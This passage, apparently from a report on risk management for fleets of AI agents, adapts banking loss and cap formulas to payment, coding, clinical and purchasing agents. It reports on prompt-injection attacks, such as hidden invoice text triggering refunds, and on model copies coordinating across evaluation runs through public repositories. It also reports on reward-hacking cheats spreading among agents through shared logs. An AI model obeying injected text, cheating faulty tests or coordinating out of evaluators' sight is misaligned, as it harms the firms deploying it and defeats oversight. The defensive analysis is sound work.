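Once a firm has grouped its agents, it has to measure what they could do. Nagaraj and Lee start from the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan that the bank would lose and the amount outstanding. Their version for an agent is

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

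Reach is the number of accounts, records, systems or dollars that the action can affect. Severity is the harm to each of them, minus what the firm can repair on average. If a task has T independent steps, each with probability h of causing harm, all the steps are harmless with probability (1 − h)^T, so the probability of harm is again 1 − (1 − h)^T.

For example, an agent that issues refunds might take 50 steps between human checks, with h at one in 1,000. The probability of a harmful action between checks is then 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.88%. The agent can reach 200 customer accounts. A harmful action would cost $50 per account, of which the firm recovers 40% on average, so the severity is $30 per account. The expected harm between checks is 0.0488 × $30 × 200, or about $293.

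Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling T always less than doubles the probability of a harmful action, although they remark that it more than doubles it when h is small. Let p be the probability for T steps. A task twice as long stays harmless only if both halves do, which has probability (1 − p)², so the probability of harm is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is less than 2p. For the refund agent, going from 50 steps to 100 raises the probability from 4.9% to 9.5%, a factor of 1.95. At 1,000 steps it is 63%. Risk could grow faster than the number of steps if one early mistake made later ones more likely, but the formula assumes that h is constant. Their results on fleets do not depend on this remark.

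The agent's exposure is $50 × 200, or $10,000. This figure counts towards a fleet limit and excludes the probability of harm and any recovery. Expected harm is more useful for deciding which agents need the most scrutiny. Nagaraj and Lee rank agents by how long they run between human checks, how reversible their actions are and how much they can reach. On that basis, an agent that makes irrevocable payments with little review needs tighter controls than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same base model. Six of the 30 agents in the index can start work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and finish it without human involvement. Deployers of these agents may have to set a maximum number of steps themselves.

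Multiplying the averages of the three factors can badly understate expected harm, because an attack may worsen all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions with 12 consequential steps each. Attacks affected 3% of the sessions. In those sessions, the chance of a financially harmful action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step. By their formula, this raises the chance of at least one such action in a session from about 5% to 91%. The share of harm the firm could recover fell from 85% to 25%, and reach grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775. Among the worst 1% of sessions, 98% had been attacked. Because the inputs are illustrative, the simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it would be in a real company.

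### Dormant permissions and shared targets

The register must include permissions that an agent holds but does not normally use. Nagaraj and Lee compare them to an undrawn credit line. Banks count part of such a line as exposure because borrowers tend to draw on it when they get into trouble. Similarly, an attacker or a confused agent may use a permission that lay idle for months. Nagaraj and Lee would apply a conversion factor to such permissions. For a fleet limit, the safest factor is 100%, which counts them in full, because exposure is the most that an agent could do and there is little data to justify a lower figure.

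Suppose the payment agents log in with the accounts-payable clerk's role, which also allows refunds of up to $50,000 a day. Their instructions never mention refunds, but an attacker could hide text in an invoice that gets an agent to issue one, and the bank would carry it out. Each agent's exposure is therefore $55,000 a day instead of $5,000. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted each agent to have a card with evidence that it has only the access it needs and doesn't inherit a human user's broad access. Here, the company could remove the refund permission to bring the exposure back down.

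Adding up the agents' reach can also give too high a figure. A thousand agents with an exposure of $55,000 each add up to $55 million, but if they all draw on one bank account that holds $8 million and has no overdraft, they can lose only $8 million before someone adds more money. Likewise, if fifty agents can each open the same 10,000 customer records, the fleet can expose 10,000 records, not 500,000. The register should name the accounts, databases and systems each agent can reach, so that the firm counts each of them once.

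### What may be added or netted

Since harms of different kinds have no common unit, the firm should keep separate totals for money, exposed data and harm to patients. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that the finance department own the limits on money, the security or privacy office those on data, and the compliance department those on breaches of rules. Only a company-wide risk committee or the board could accept more exposed data in return for smaller financial losses.

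Even within one kind of harm, opposite positions cancel only under narrow conditions. Suppose one trading agent has bought 100 wheat contracts and another at the same firm has sold 100 identical ones. If the price changes, one agent gains what the other loses, so the firm can count their combined position as zero. But this works only for positions they already hold. If each agent may trade up to 100 contracts in either direction, a false news story could lead both to sell, so their permissions create an exposure of 200 contracts. Payment errors do not cancel either. If the company overpays one supplier by $4,000 and underpays another by the same amount, it has to correct both payments.

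Nagaraj and Lee use netting for a different purpose, which is to compare the harm an agent could do with what its controls could prevent or reverse. They allow it only within one type of harm, and only if that harm is reversible. Their containment-mismatch index can be written as

M = a·R − e·C

Here R is the agent's reach and C is the amount of harm that its controls can prevent or reverse. The weight a measures how much of the reach is active under current conditions, and e measures how well the controls are working, from 0 to 1. The controls can handle what the agent could do if M is negative, but not if it is positive.

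In their example, R is 1 and C is 1.5. In calm conditions a is 0.3 and e is 1, so M = 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.20. Under stress a rises to 2.2 and e falls to 0.4, so M = 2.2 − 0.6 = +1.60. The agent has the same permissions and controls in both cases, but under stress it uses permissions that are normally dormant, while its reviewers have more to check than they can manage. The firm would have to raise C from 1.5 to 5.5 to bring M back to zero under stress.

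The value of 2.2 is hard to reconcile with Nagaraj and Lee's definition of reach as the harm an agent can do when its permissions are fully active. By that definition, a should never exceed 1 unless some permissions are missing from the register. The example still works when a is 1, since M is then 1 − 0.6 = +0.40.

A more serious problem is that Nagaraj and Lee add up the index across the fleet, even though one agent's spare controls may be of no use to another. A tool that reverses changes in one system usually cannot reverse them in another. If one agent has an index of −5 and another has +4, the total of −1 looks safe even when the first agent's controls cannot help the second. Unless the agents share their controls, the firm should add up only the positive values, which here gives +4. Because the index counts controls that may fail, it is better for checking whether controls can keep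 up than for setting the cap.

### A coding fleet

Nagaraj and Lee apply their framework to a fleet of agents that write, merge and release code. These agents can cause outages, lose data or introduce security flaws. The company can usually end an outage by restoring the previous version of the software, and it can repair a security flaw caught in time. But it cannot undo some actions, such as deleting a production database (one that holds a live service's data) or overwriting a project's recorded history.

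Suppose a company runs services numbered 1 to 40 and has 300 coding agents. Of these, 120 run on Composer 2 and can release code to services 1 to 20. Another 80 run directly on Kimi K2.5 and can release code to services 11 to 30 and delete four production databases. The other 100 run on Claude and can release code to services 21 to 40 and delete three databases, one of which the Kimi agents can also delete. All 300 agents install software packages from the same source.

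| Agents counted together | Agents | Services they could take down | Databases they could delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 only | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 | 200 | 30 | 4 |
| All agents that use the package source | 300 | 40 | 6 |

If the company counts Composer 2 separately, it will conclude that the agents on that model cannot delete any databases. But a flaw inherited from Kimi could affect 200 agents, some of which can delete four databases. A malicious package could affect all 300 agents. The company therefore needs one limit for the Kimi family and another for everything that depends on the package source.

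The company could lower its exposure to outages by releasing changes in stages. If agents may have unverified changes on at most four services at a time, a shared fault can take down only those four through new releases. Staged releases would not protect the databases, because an agent can delete one without releasing any code. The company should count all six databases in full unless it has backups that the agents cannot reach. The credentials in the register will show whether the agents can reach the backups, because a login that opens both a database and its backup lets an agent destroy both.

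### A clinical-triage fleet

Nagaraj and Lee also apply their framework to a group of assistants that use one clinical model and one system of patient records to recommend how urgently each patient needs care. The main danger is a shared fault, because the assistants do not directly compromise one another. Such a fault could come from a model update or a new illness that the model assesses badly. Reach is the number of patients whose care the recommendations influence in a shift. A clinician can overrule a bad recommendation, but once someone has acted on it, the harm to the patient may be permanent.

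Suppose a hospital has 50 AI assistants that each assess 60 patients a shift, or 3,000 in total, of whom 300 are urgent. Clinicians have time to check 400 recommendations before anyone acts on them, so they can check every urgent case. Then a new illness doubles the number of urgent patients to 600, and the busier clinicians can check only 250. The hospital would now treat at least 350 urgent patients on unchecked recommendations. The total number of patients has not changed, so a limit on that total would not catch the problem, and the hospital should instead cap the number of unchecked urgent cases.

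Adding assistants would not help, because they all run on the same model. A faster audit after the shift would not help either, because the hospital would already have acted on the recommendations. Nagaraj and Lee recommend having a clinician sign off on every high-risk decision or having fewer of the assistants handle such cases. But a delay that is harmless for a payment could injure an urgent patient, so the hospital needs staff who can take over the remaining cases immediately if the fleet reaches its limit.

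Patient records need a separate limit. Each assistant sees 60 patients a shift, but its login may open the records of all 200,000 people the hospital has ever treated. The fleet's data exposure is then 200,000 records, the same as if the hospital had only one assistant.

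## Measuring how often the agents err together

A register shows what a firm's agents have in common, but not how often they fail together as a result. The firm has to measure that to decide, for example, whether a fine-tuned model still makes its parent's errors, and to calculate how much the fleet could lose in a day.

### Six causes of joint error

Agents can err together because they share a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but there are five other common causes. Each needs a different remedy, so a firm should test for them separately.

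| Cause | Example with payment agents | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Every copy misreads the same invoice layout | Change the model and nothing else |
| Shared prompt | The template doesn't say which of two totals to pay | Rewrite the instructions |
| Shared data feed | The supplier database lists a wrong amount | Correct the data |
| Model update | The new version reads credit notes as bills | Run both versions on the same cases |
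| An attack that works on every copy | Hidden text in an invoice redirects the payment | Show the same attack to many copies |
| Copying | One agent records a shortcut in a shared file and others adopt it | Compare agents that can see each other's work with agents that can't |

Prompts can matter as much as the model. Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. A company that gives a thousand agents the same template loses this variety.

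A shared feed can lead agents to the same views even if they run on different models. *Fin-Bias* (2026) compared models' views of stocks with those of human analysts. Leading commercial models agreed with the analysts in roughly 85% to 90% of cases even when the reports they read left out the analysts' ratings. When the ratings were included, many models' average agreement rose above 90%. Agreeing with analysts is an error only when the analysts are wrong, but in those cases most of the agents will be wrong too.

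Attacks may also work across models. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a persuasive message, unlike a technical exploit, targets a task rather than one piece of software, so it might fool agents on several models. They do not establish how often this happens.

### A measurement procedure

The following test measures joint errors directly.

1. Take the agents' real configurations from the register, with the model version, prompt, tools and settings that they use in daily work.
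2. Collect cases of every type that the agents handle. Define an error, and the worst acceptable result, before running anything.
3. Run many copies on every case without letting them see each other's work. Record the size and direction of each error.
4. Calculate how often one agent errs, how often two agents err on the same case, and the largest share of agents that err on any one case.
5. Change one shared item at a time, such as the model or the prompt, and run the test again.
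6. Repeat the test under stress, for example with false news in the data feed, hidden instructions in documents or a new model version. Then let the agents read each other's work.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends setting minimum results before the runs and suggests more repeats where results vary or mistakes would be costly. It reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score.

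Keeping the copies apart can be difficult. Anderson says the UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. Some used accounts that other agents had created. Testers should reset files and accounts between runs, or they may mistake copied errors for a flaw in the weights.

To see how the calculation works, suppose ten copies process the same 100 invoices. On one invoice all ten err. On four others, a single copy errs. That makes 14 errors in 1,000 runs, so one agent's error rate p is 1.4%. Each invoice has 45 possible pairs of copies, or 4,500 pairs in total. Both copies err in 45 of them, so the joint error rate q is 1%. The two main results are

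Chance that a second agent errs if the first did = q/p = 71%

Error correlation = (q − p²)/(p − p²) = 0.71

If each agent errs with probability p, two agents both err with probability p² when their errors are unrelated, and with probability p when they always err together. The correlation measures how far the joint error rate is from p² towards p. The two results are almost equal here only because errors are rare. For errors measured in dollars, the firm can calculate the ordinary correlation between two agents' amounts across the cases.

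This test shows what would happen if every agent received the same invoice. In daily work they receive different ones, so the firm should also compare one agent's errors on one invoice with another agent's errors on a different invoice in the same format. If those errors coincide too, a new format could affect the whole fleet. If they don't, the cause is probably particular to one invoice, which only one agent will normally see.

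Running more copies is a poor substitute for collecting more cases. A thousand copies each processing the same 100 invoices produce 100,000 results, but they show how the fleet handles only those 100 invoices.

### How a low correlation can hide joint failure

The error correlation is an average over all cases, so it can be low even if the whole fleet sometimes fails at once. The table compares two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 payment agents. Each case is a day when all the agents receive the same kind of invoice.

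| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% of days, 1% of agents err | 99.9% of days, 1.9% of agents err |
| Hard cases | 10% of days, 11% of agents err | 0.1% of days, all agents err |
| Average error rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Error correlation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a second agent errs if the first did | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Loss on a hard day, at $4,000 per error | About $440,000 | $4 million |

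The two fleets have nearly the same averages. But on a hard day, a company that can bear a loss of $500,000 would usually survive with Fleet A, while with Fleet B it would lose $4 million. The procedure therefore also records the largest share of agents that err on any one case.

Even that figure helps only if the test includes a hard case. A random sample of 500 cases would miss all of Fleet B's hard cases about 61% of the time, and the errors would then look unrelated. The company would need about 3,000 random cases for a 95% chance of including one. It could search for hard cases with less effort by deliberately changing formats, corrupting records and planting attacks.

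Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, show how a small change can expose a joint failure. They had four language models trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each agent received a private hint about the value that was right 70% of the time. When white meant good news and blue bad, no agent mistakenly sold on good news and bought on bad.

Hansen and Lee then reversed the usual colours, making red the good signal and green the bad one. The instructions still explained what each colour meant, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong. The average error rate across the four models was about a quarter, but a fleet running only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed completely. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar results with either colour scheme. Both models are now old, so the experiment is useful mainly as an example of a stress test.

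### How much copies of one model vary

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Several studies have run one model repeatedly to see how much this matters.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from repeated runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks. Score variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. Dividing 0.143 by the sum of the two gives 0.78, which can be read as the correlation between two runs on the same task.

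The failures coincided much more often than chance would predict. Sonnet failed about 81% of individual runs. If those failures had been independent, it would have failed all five runs on about 34% of the tasks, but it did so on 72%. This is partly because some tasks were too hard for it. A fleet's loss is the same size whatever the cause, because the agents fail together either way, but the cause affects the remedy, since changing models won't help with a task that is hard for every model.

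Copies can also be less alike. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 through the same 32 coding scenarios five times, choosing a mid-range model because its results were likely to vary. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 between runs. For a fleet limit, the scenario it failed every time is the most worrying, because every copy would probably fail it.

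Standard reliability measures need care when applied to fleets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task. An agent that fails every time therefore counts as perfectly consistent, although a fleet of such agents is the most dangerous kind. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) estimates the chance that several runs of a task all succeed. A firm setting a fleet limit also needs the chance that they all fail. For Sonnet, all five runs succeeded on 14% of tasks, and all five failed on 72%.

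Results are more mixed for tasks that require judgement. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had GPT-5.2 analyse the same futures trades that 164 human research teams had studied earlier. The 158 AI runs and the human teams estimated how six features of the market had changed over time. For five of the six features, the middle 80% of estimates spanned a narrower range for the AI than for the humans. For the clients' share of trading volume, that range was 0.1 percentage points wide for the AI and 3.7 for the humans.

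The AI runs were so similar because they kept choosing the same methods. For example, most estimated change over time by fitting a straight line, while the human teams used a wider range of methods. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. On the more complex questions, the typical AI estimate also tended to differ from the typical human one, so averaging more runs would not have removed the difference. But Huang and colleagues measured distance from the human results, not from a known truth, and they do not claim that the AI was wrong where it differed.

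The exception was a question about how often clients used market orders, where the middle 80% of AI estimates covered 120 points, compared with 2.5 for the humans. One model can therefore give nearly identical answers to one question and widely scattered answers to another from the same data, so a firm should report results separately for each type of task.

In daily work, a firm often doesn't know yet which actions were wrong, so it can only see how often the agents agree. The Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign, but it is hard to know how much agreement to expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers to open-ended requests from each of 25 models and found that different models often gave very similar answers.

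Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. A firm would make the same mistake if it counted all agreement between its payment agents as evidence of a shared flaw, since they usually agree because they have read the invoice correctly.

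### The trading panel of Ross and colleagues

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly different models trade. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the recent price trend, the volatility, the analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

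Buying an underpriced asset is sensible, so Ross and colleagues removed each model's response to mispricing from its trades. For each model, they fitted a line that predicted its trades from the price gap, then subtracted the predicted trades from the actual ones. They calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

More capable pairs had higher correlations. Ross and colleagues examined two factors, a pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same provider. Together, these explained 47.5% of the variation in the correlations when capability was measured by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, and 58% when it was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a provider had no significant effect with either measure.

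The correlation also limited the benefit of combining models. The leftover behaviour of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. This floor equals the average correlation times the variance of one model, so the average correlation was about 0.48. By the formula for the effective number, even a very large group of such models would count as only about two independent ones.

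These results are limited evidence about errors, because the models all saw the same price trends and analysts' opinions, and a sensible trader might react to those too. Ross and colleagues accept that some of the leftover behaviour may be well reasoned. Their correlation therefore measures how similarly the models trade, which matters for pressure on a market, but not how often they lose money together. The sample is also small. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could change many of the results.

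Averaging answers also raises the measured correlation. Suppose half the variance of a single answer is random and the other half is common to all the models. Two single answers would then have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five answers divides the random part by five, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 0.83. A payment agent acts on one answer, so a firm should calculate its correlations from single runs.

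The panel's main limitation is that it compares different models, whereas most fleets consist of copies of one model. Ross and colleagues give a formula that relates the two cases. They divide the variance of the leftover behaviour into parts due to the model family, the shared environment and the individual agent. If these parts are 3, 2 and 5, two agents from one family have a correlation of (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. Two agents from different families share only the environment, so their correlation is 2/10, or 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is the effect of the shared family.

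A firm can use the same subtraction in step 5 of the procedure, when it changes the model and nothing else. But the numbers above are only an illustration, and copies of one model need their own test because the panel did not measure them. The environment can include less obvious things than news, such as starting holdings. In Ross and colleagues' market simulation, agents that started with identical holdings ran out of cash or stock at about the same time.

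### Agents that copy one another

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each agent could see the price and the earlier trades, unlike the agents described so far, which worked alone. It could therefore ignore its own hint and follow the crowd. The experiment repeated one that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The AI agents followed their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The agents traded the same way whatever their hint was in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the agents disregarded their hints in this way, they traded against the crowd.

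The agents' explanations show why. Most of them valued the asset using only their own hint, so after a good hint they valued it at 70% of 100, or 70. These agents sold if earlier buyers had pushed the price above 70, without considering that those buyers might have had good hints too.

The agents herded more once the instructions told them when following others would benefit them. In one version with these instructions, they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, although doing so would have benefited them in 82%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that an agent's tendency to follow others depends on its instructions, which the firm writes.

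This result is reassuring about copying but not about joint error in general. Each agent in the experiment had its own hint, so agents that trusted their hints often acted differently from one another. If a thousand agents receive the same false story from one feed and trust it, they will all act alike. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk of many traders using the same model.

Agents copy each other much more in some other settings. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents on 13 models recommend songs from their titles and lyrics, with each group of agents running on a single model. Separate groups on the same model chose nearly the same favourites when the agents could not see how many recommendations each song already had. When agents could see these counts, songs that got ahead early attracted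 more recommendations, and the groups ended up with different favourites. For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' own appeal did.

On average, seeing the counts changed the agents' choices four to nine times as much as it had changed people's choices in an earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and chose which to download. More capable models were influenced less, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was sorted by popularity.

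The strongest evidence of harmful copying comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by using a cheat that the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

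An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. If a firm blocks a bad action but leaves it visible in a shared log, other agents may still learn the method.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The shared model alone can't explain this, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of the same size that could see no earlier work. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

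Instructions could produce the same behaviour without any copying. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. In a real fleet, a sentence like that in a shared template would reach every agent at once.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often this happens in companies.

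The three studies probably disagree because they gave agents different reasons to copy. Hansen and Lee's agents had a useful hint of their own, while those in the song experiment had only taste to guide them. Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly. In one of Vaid's experiments, just seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. A firm should therefore test for copying on tasks where its agents get stuck, as well as on tasks they can do.

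### How mutual response creates joint risk

Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically how agents that respond to one another can create a joint risk even if they share no model, prompt or tool. Suppose each agent has losses of its own that are unrelated to anyone else's. It also adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss, perhaps because it accepts some of the wrong amounts that they have entered. Let u be the average of the agents' own losses and A the fleet's average loss. Averaging over all the agents gives

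A = u + λA, so A = u/(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5, the fleet loses twice as much as it would if the agents ignored each other. But as long as λ stays the same, the larger losses are not much less predictable. In a large fleet, the agents' own losses average out, so u, and therefore A, is nearly constant from day to day.

That changes if agents rely on each other more on difficult days. Suppose each payment agent's own losses average $40 a day. On normal days λ is 0.2, so the average loss per agent is $40/0.8, or $50. On one day in a hundred, the agents are short of information and λ rises to 0.8, so the average loss rises to $40/0.2, or $200. A fleet of 1,000 agents loses about $50,000 on a normal day and $200,000 on a difficult one. Adding more agents does not reduce this difference, because λ rises for all of them at the same time.

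The agents in this model still share the same difficult day. Nagaraj and Lee prove that splitting the fleet into groups that don't interact reduces the risk only if the groups have their difficult days at different times. A market panic would affect all the groups at once. Nagaraj and Lee also describe the rise of λ under stress as a conjecture that no experiment has tested. A firm could test it by measuring how often its agents adopt each other's errors, first under normal conditions and then with missing data or a tight deadline.

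In a related model, a compromised agent can spread harm through shared software or by persuading other agents to act. Suppose each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average through software and 0.4 through persuasion. An outbreak that spread by only one route would die out, because each agent would compromise fewer than one other on average. With both routes, the average is 1.2, and an outbreak could spread to about 31% of a large fleet. This assumes that an agent compromised by either route can spread harm by both. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, the outbreak would still die out.

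A firm cannot tell from its total losses whether its agents influenced one another or reacted to the same cause, since both make losses rise together. Nagaraj and Lee recommend changing which agents can communicate. For example, the payment company could split its fleet at random into small teams and turn off the shared files for half the teams. If agents err together more often in the teams that keep the files, copying is the likely cause.

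## Calculating the fleet's loss and setting the cap

A firm that has measured how often its agents err together can calculate how much it would lose in a bad month, then reduce the agents' spending authority until it could absorb that loss. The calculation is simple, but the inputs are harder to get, especially the probability of a shared fault that has never happened.

### A thousand purchasing agents

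A hypothetical retailer has a thousand agents that order stock. Each can commit up to $20,000 a month before a person reviews its orders, so the fleet's exposure is $20 million. In any month, each agent has a 1% chance of misjudging demand and spending its full $20,000 on goods that will not sell. The retailer can recover half the money by returning the goods, so each error costs $10,000. The fleet makes ten errors a month on average, for an expected loss of $100,000.

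If the errors are independent, their number will rarely be far from ten, with a standard deviation of about 3. Fewer than one month in a thousand will have more than 21 errors, so a 1-in-1,000 bad month costs about $210,000.

Now suppose that all the errors come from one shared fault, such as a false report of a shortage. The fault occurs in one month out of 60 on average, or once in five years, and misleads 60% of the agents. Each agent still has a 1% chance of erring in a given month (1/60 × 60%), and the expected loss is still $100,000 a month. But the fleet loses nothing in 59 months out of 60 and about $6 million in the other.

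| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent errs in a month | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss in a month | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss in a typical month | About $100,000 | Nothing |
| Loss in a 1-in-1,000 bad month | About $210,000 | About $6 million |

The fleet with the shared fault looks safer for most of its life, with an 82% chance of getting through its first year without an error. A manager who judged the two fleets by their records would probably mistakenly raise the limits of the fleet with the shared fault.

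A real fleet would have both unrelated errors and shared faults. Ten or twenty unrelated errors in the month of the fault would add only $100,000 or $200,000 to the $6 million, so the shared fault determines how large the cap can be.

### From a tolerance to a cap

The retailer's owners decide that they could bear a loss of $2 million from one fault. The loss is the fleet's total authority, times the share of agents misled, times the share of the money that the retailer cannot recover. Turning this around gives

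Cap on total authority = tolerance / (share misled × share not recovered)

= $2 million / (0.6 × 0.5) = about $6.7 million

The retailer must therefore withdraw two thirds of the $20 million it had given its agents. If the agents' errors were independent, it could have kept the limits unchanged, because even a 1-in-1,000 month would cost only about a tenth of what the owners can bear.

The retailer can set the share misled at the largest share of its agents that erred on any one test case. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) suggests that 60% may be too low for some faults. The paper analyses published test runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction, planted in a shared resource. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered an instruction took the same type of outside action, such as making a payment or sending a message.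 The lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. These figures measure how many agents took the same type of action, not how much money was lost, but a retailer that assumed 84% would have to lower its cap to $4.8 million.

The recovery rate is easy to overestimate because firms usually learn it from errors that happen one at a time. A supplier that accepts returns from one agent may refuse them from 600 agents in the same week. In a simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, a shared trigger cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The fleet then exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, although its accounts still showed it within budget. If the retailer's recovery rate fell from 50% to 25%, a cap of $6.7 million would allow a loss of $3 million. Any price changes caused by the agents' own orders would add to that loss.

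### Dividing the cap among the agents

The retailer can divide $6.7 million among its agents in several ways, and some of them do not keep the loss within $2 million.

| Method | Limit per agent | Total authority | Largest loss if the fault misleads 60% of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all 1,000 agents | $6,667 | $6.7 million | $2 million |
| Only 333 agents | $20,000 | $6.7 million | $2 million |
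| Shared pool | $20,000 | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Smaller shared pool | $20,000 | $4 million | $2 million |

With equal shares, 600 misled agents can commit at most $4 million between them, and the retailer recovers half. But any order above $6,667 must go to a human, even if most of the other agents are idle. Running only 333 agents allows large orders but leaves two thirds of the fleet unused.

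In a shared pool, each agent can still commit $20,000, and ordering stops when the total reaches the cap. A false report of a shortage makes the misled agents order immediately, while the others order as usual. The 600 misled agents could order $12 million of goods, so they could use up a pool of $6.7 million by themselves. The retailer therefore has to assume that misled agents could spend the whole pool, which lowers the cap to $4 million.

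The smaller pool may still be more useful than equal shares. If 150 agents each need to place a $20,000 order in a normal month, a $4 million pool covers all of them, but equal shares would block every order.

The retailer could also give some agents higher limits than others, but it should then add up the 600 largest limits, because the fault may mislead those agents. Suppose 100 agents keep limits of $20,000 each and the other 900 share the remaining $4.7 million equally. If the fault misleads the first 100 and 500 of the others, the loss is about $4.6 million.

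Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared some of these methods in a simulation with 50 purchasing agents, a limit of $50,000 per purchase and a tolerance of $250,000 a day. A sudden rise in a supplier's price led all the agents to try to buy at once. With limits only on individual agents, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the tolerance fixed, a fleet of ten stayed within it, but a fleet of a thousand reached 48 times the tolerance. A shared pool kept every run within the tolerance as long as it charged each purchase correctly.

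The pool let one group of agents use up budget that another group needed. When one group misbehaved, an innocent group completed only 48% of its work. This rose to 89% when the simulation gave the groups separate budgets within the total, with one group's budget set at 60% of the pool. When each agent was limited to 5% of the pool, colluding agents could move $200,000 instead of $459,000. The inputs were illustrative, but a firm can easily copy the remedy by combining a pool with a ceiling for each department and each agent.

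### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A firm with several fleets and many possible faults may want one number for its risk. Value at risk is the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) gives the exact definition at a level α, such as 98%, for a loss L:

Value at risk = the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

Before the retailer cuts its limits, the fleet with the shared fault loses nothing in 59 months out of 60, or 98.3% of the time. Value at risk at 98%, the smallest amount that covers losses in 98% of months, is therefore zero. It would still be zero if the fault cost $60 million instead of $6 million. With the $6 million fault, value at risk at 99% is $6 million.

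Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. The worst 2% of months consist of the months with the fault, which make up 1.67% of all months, and another 0.33% with no loss. The average is

(1.67% × $6 million + 0.33% × $0) / 2% = $5 million

Averaging all losses at or above the value at risk, a common shortcut for calculating expected shortfall, gives the wrong answer here. Because the value at risk is zero and no loss is below zero, the average includes every month and comes to $100,000, a fiftieth of the correct figure. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) showed that the usual definitions agree for smoothly distributed losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps, as it does for losses from shared faults. A firm should therefore check which definition its software uses.

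Value at risk can also rise when a firm combines two unrelated risks. Suppose the retailer has two such fleets whose faults are independent. Each has a value at risk of zero at the 98% level, but the chance of at least one fault in a month is 3.3%, so their combined value at risk is $6 million. Expected shortfall gives a more sensible result. It is $5 million for each fleet and about $6.1 million for both, less than the $10 million sum, because the two faults rarely happen in the same month.

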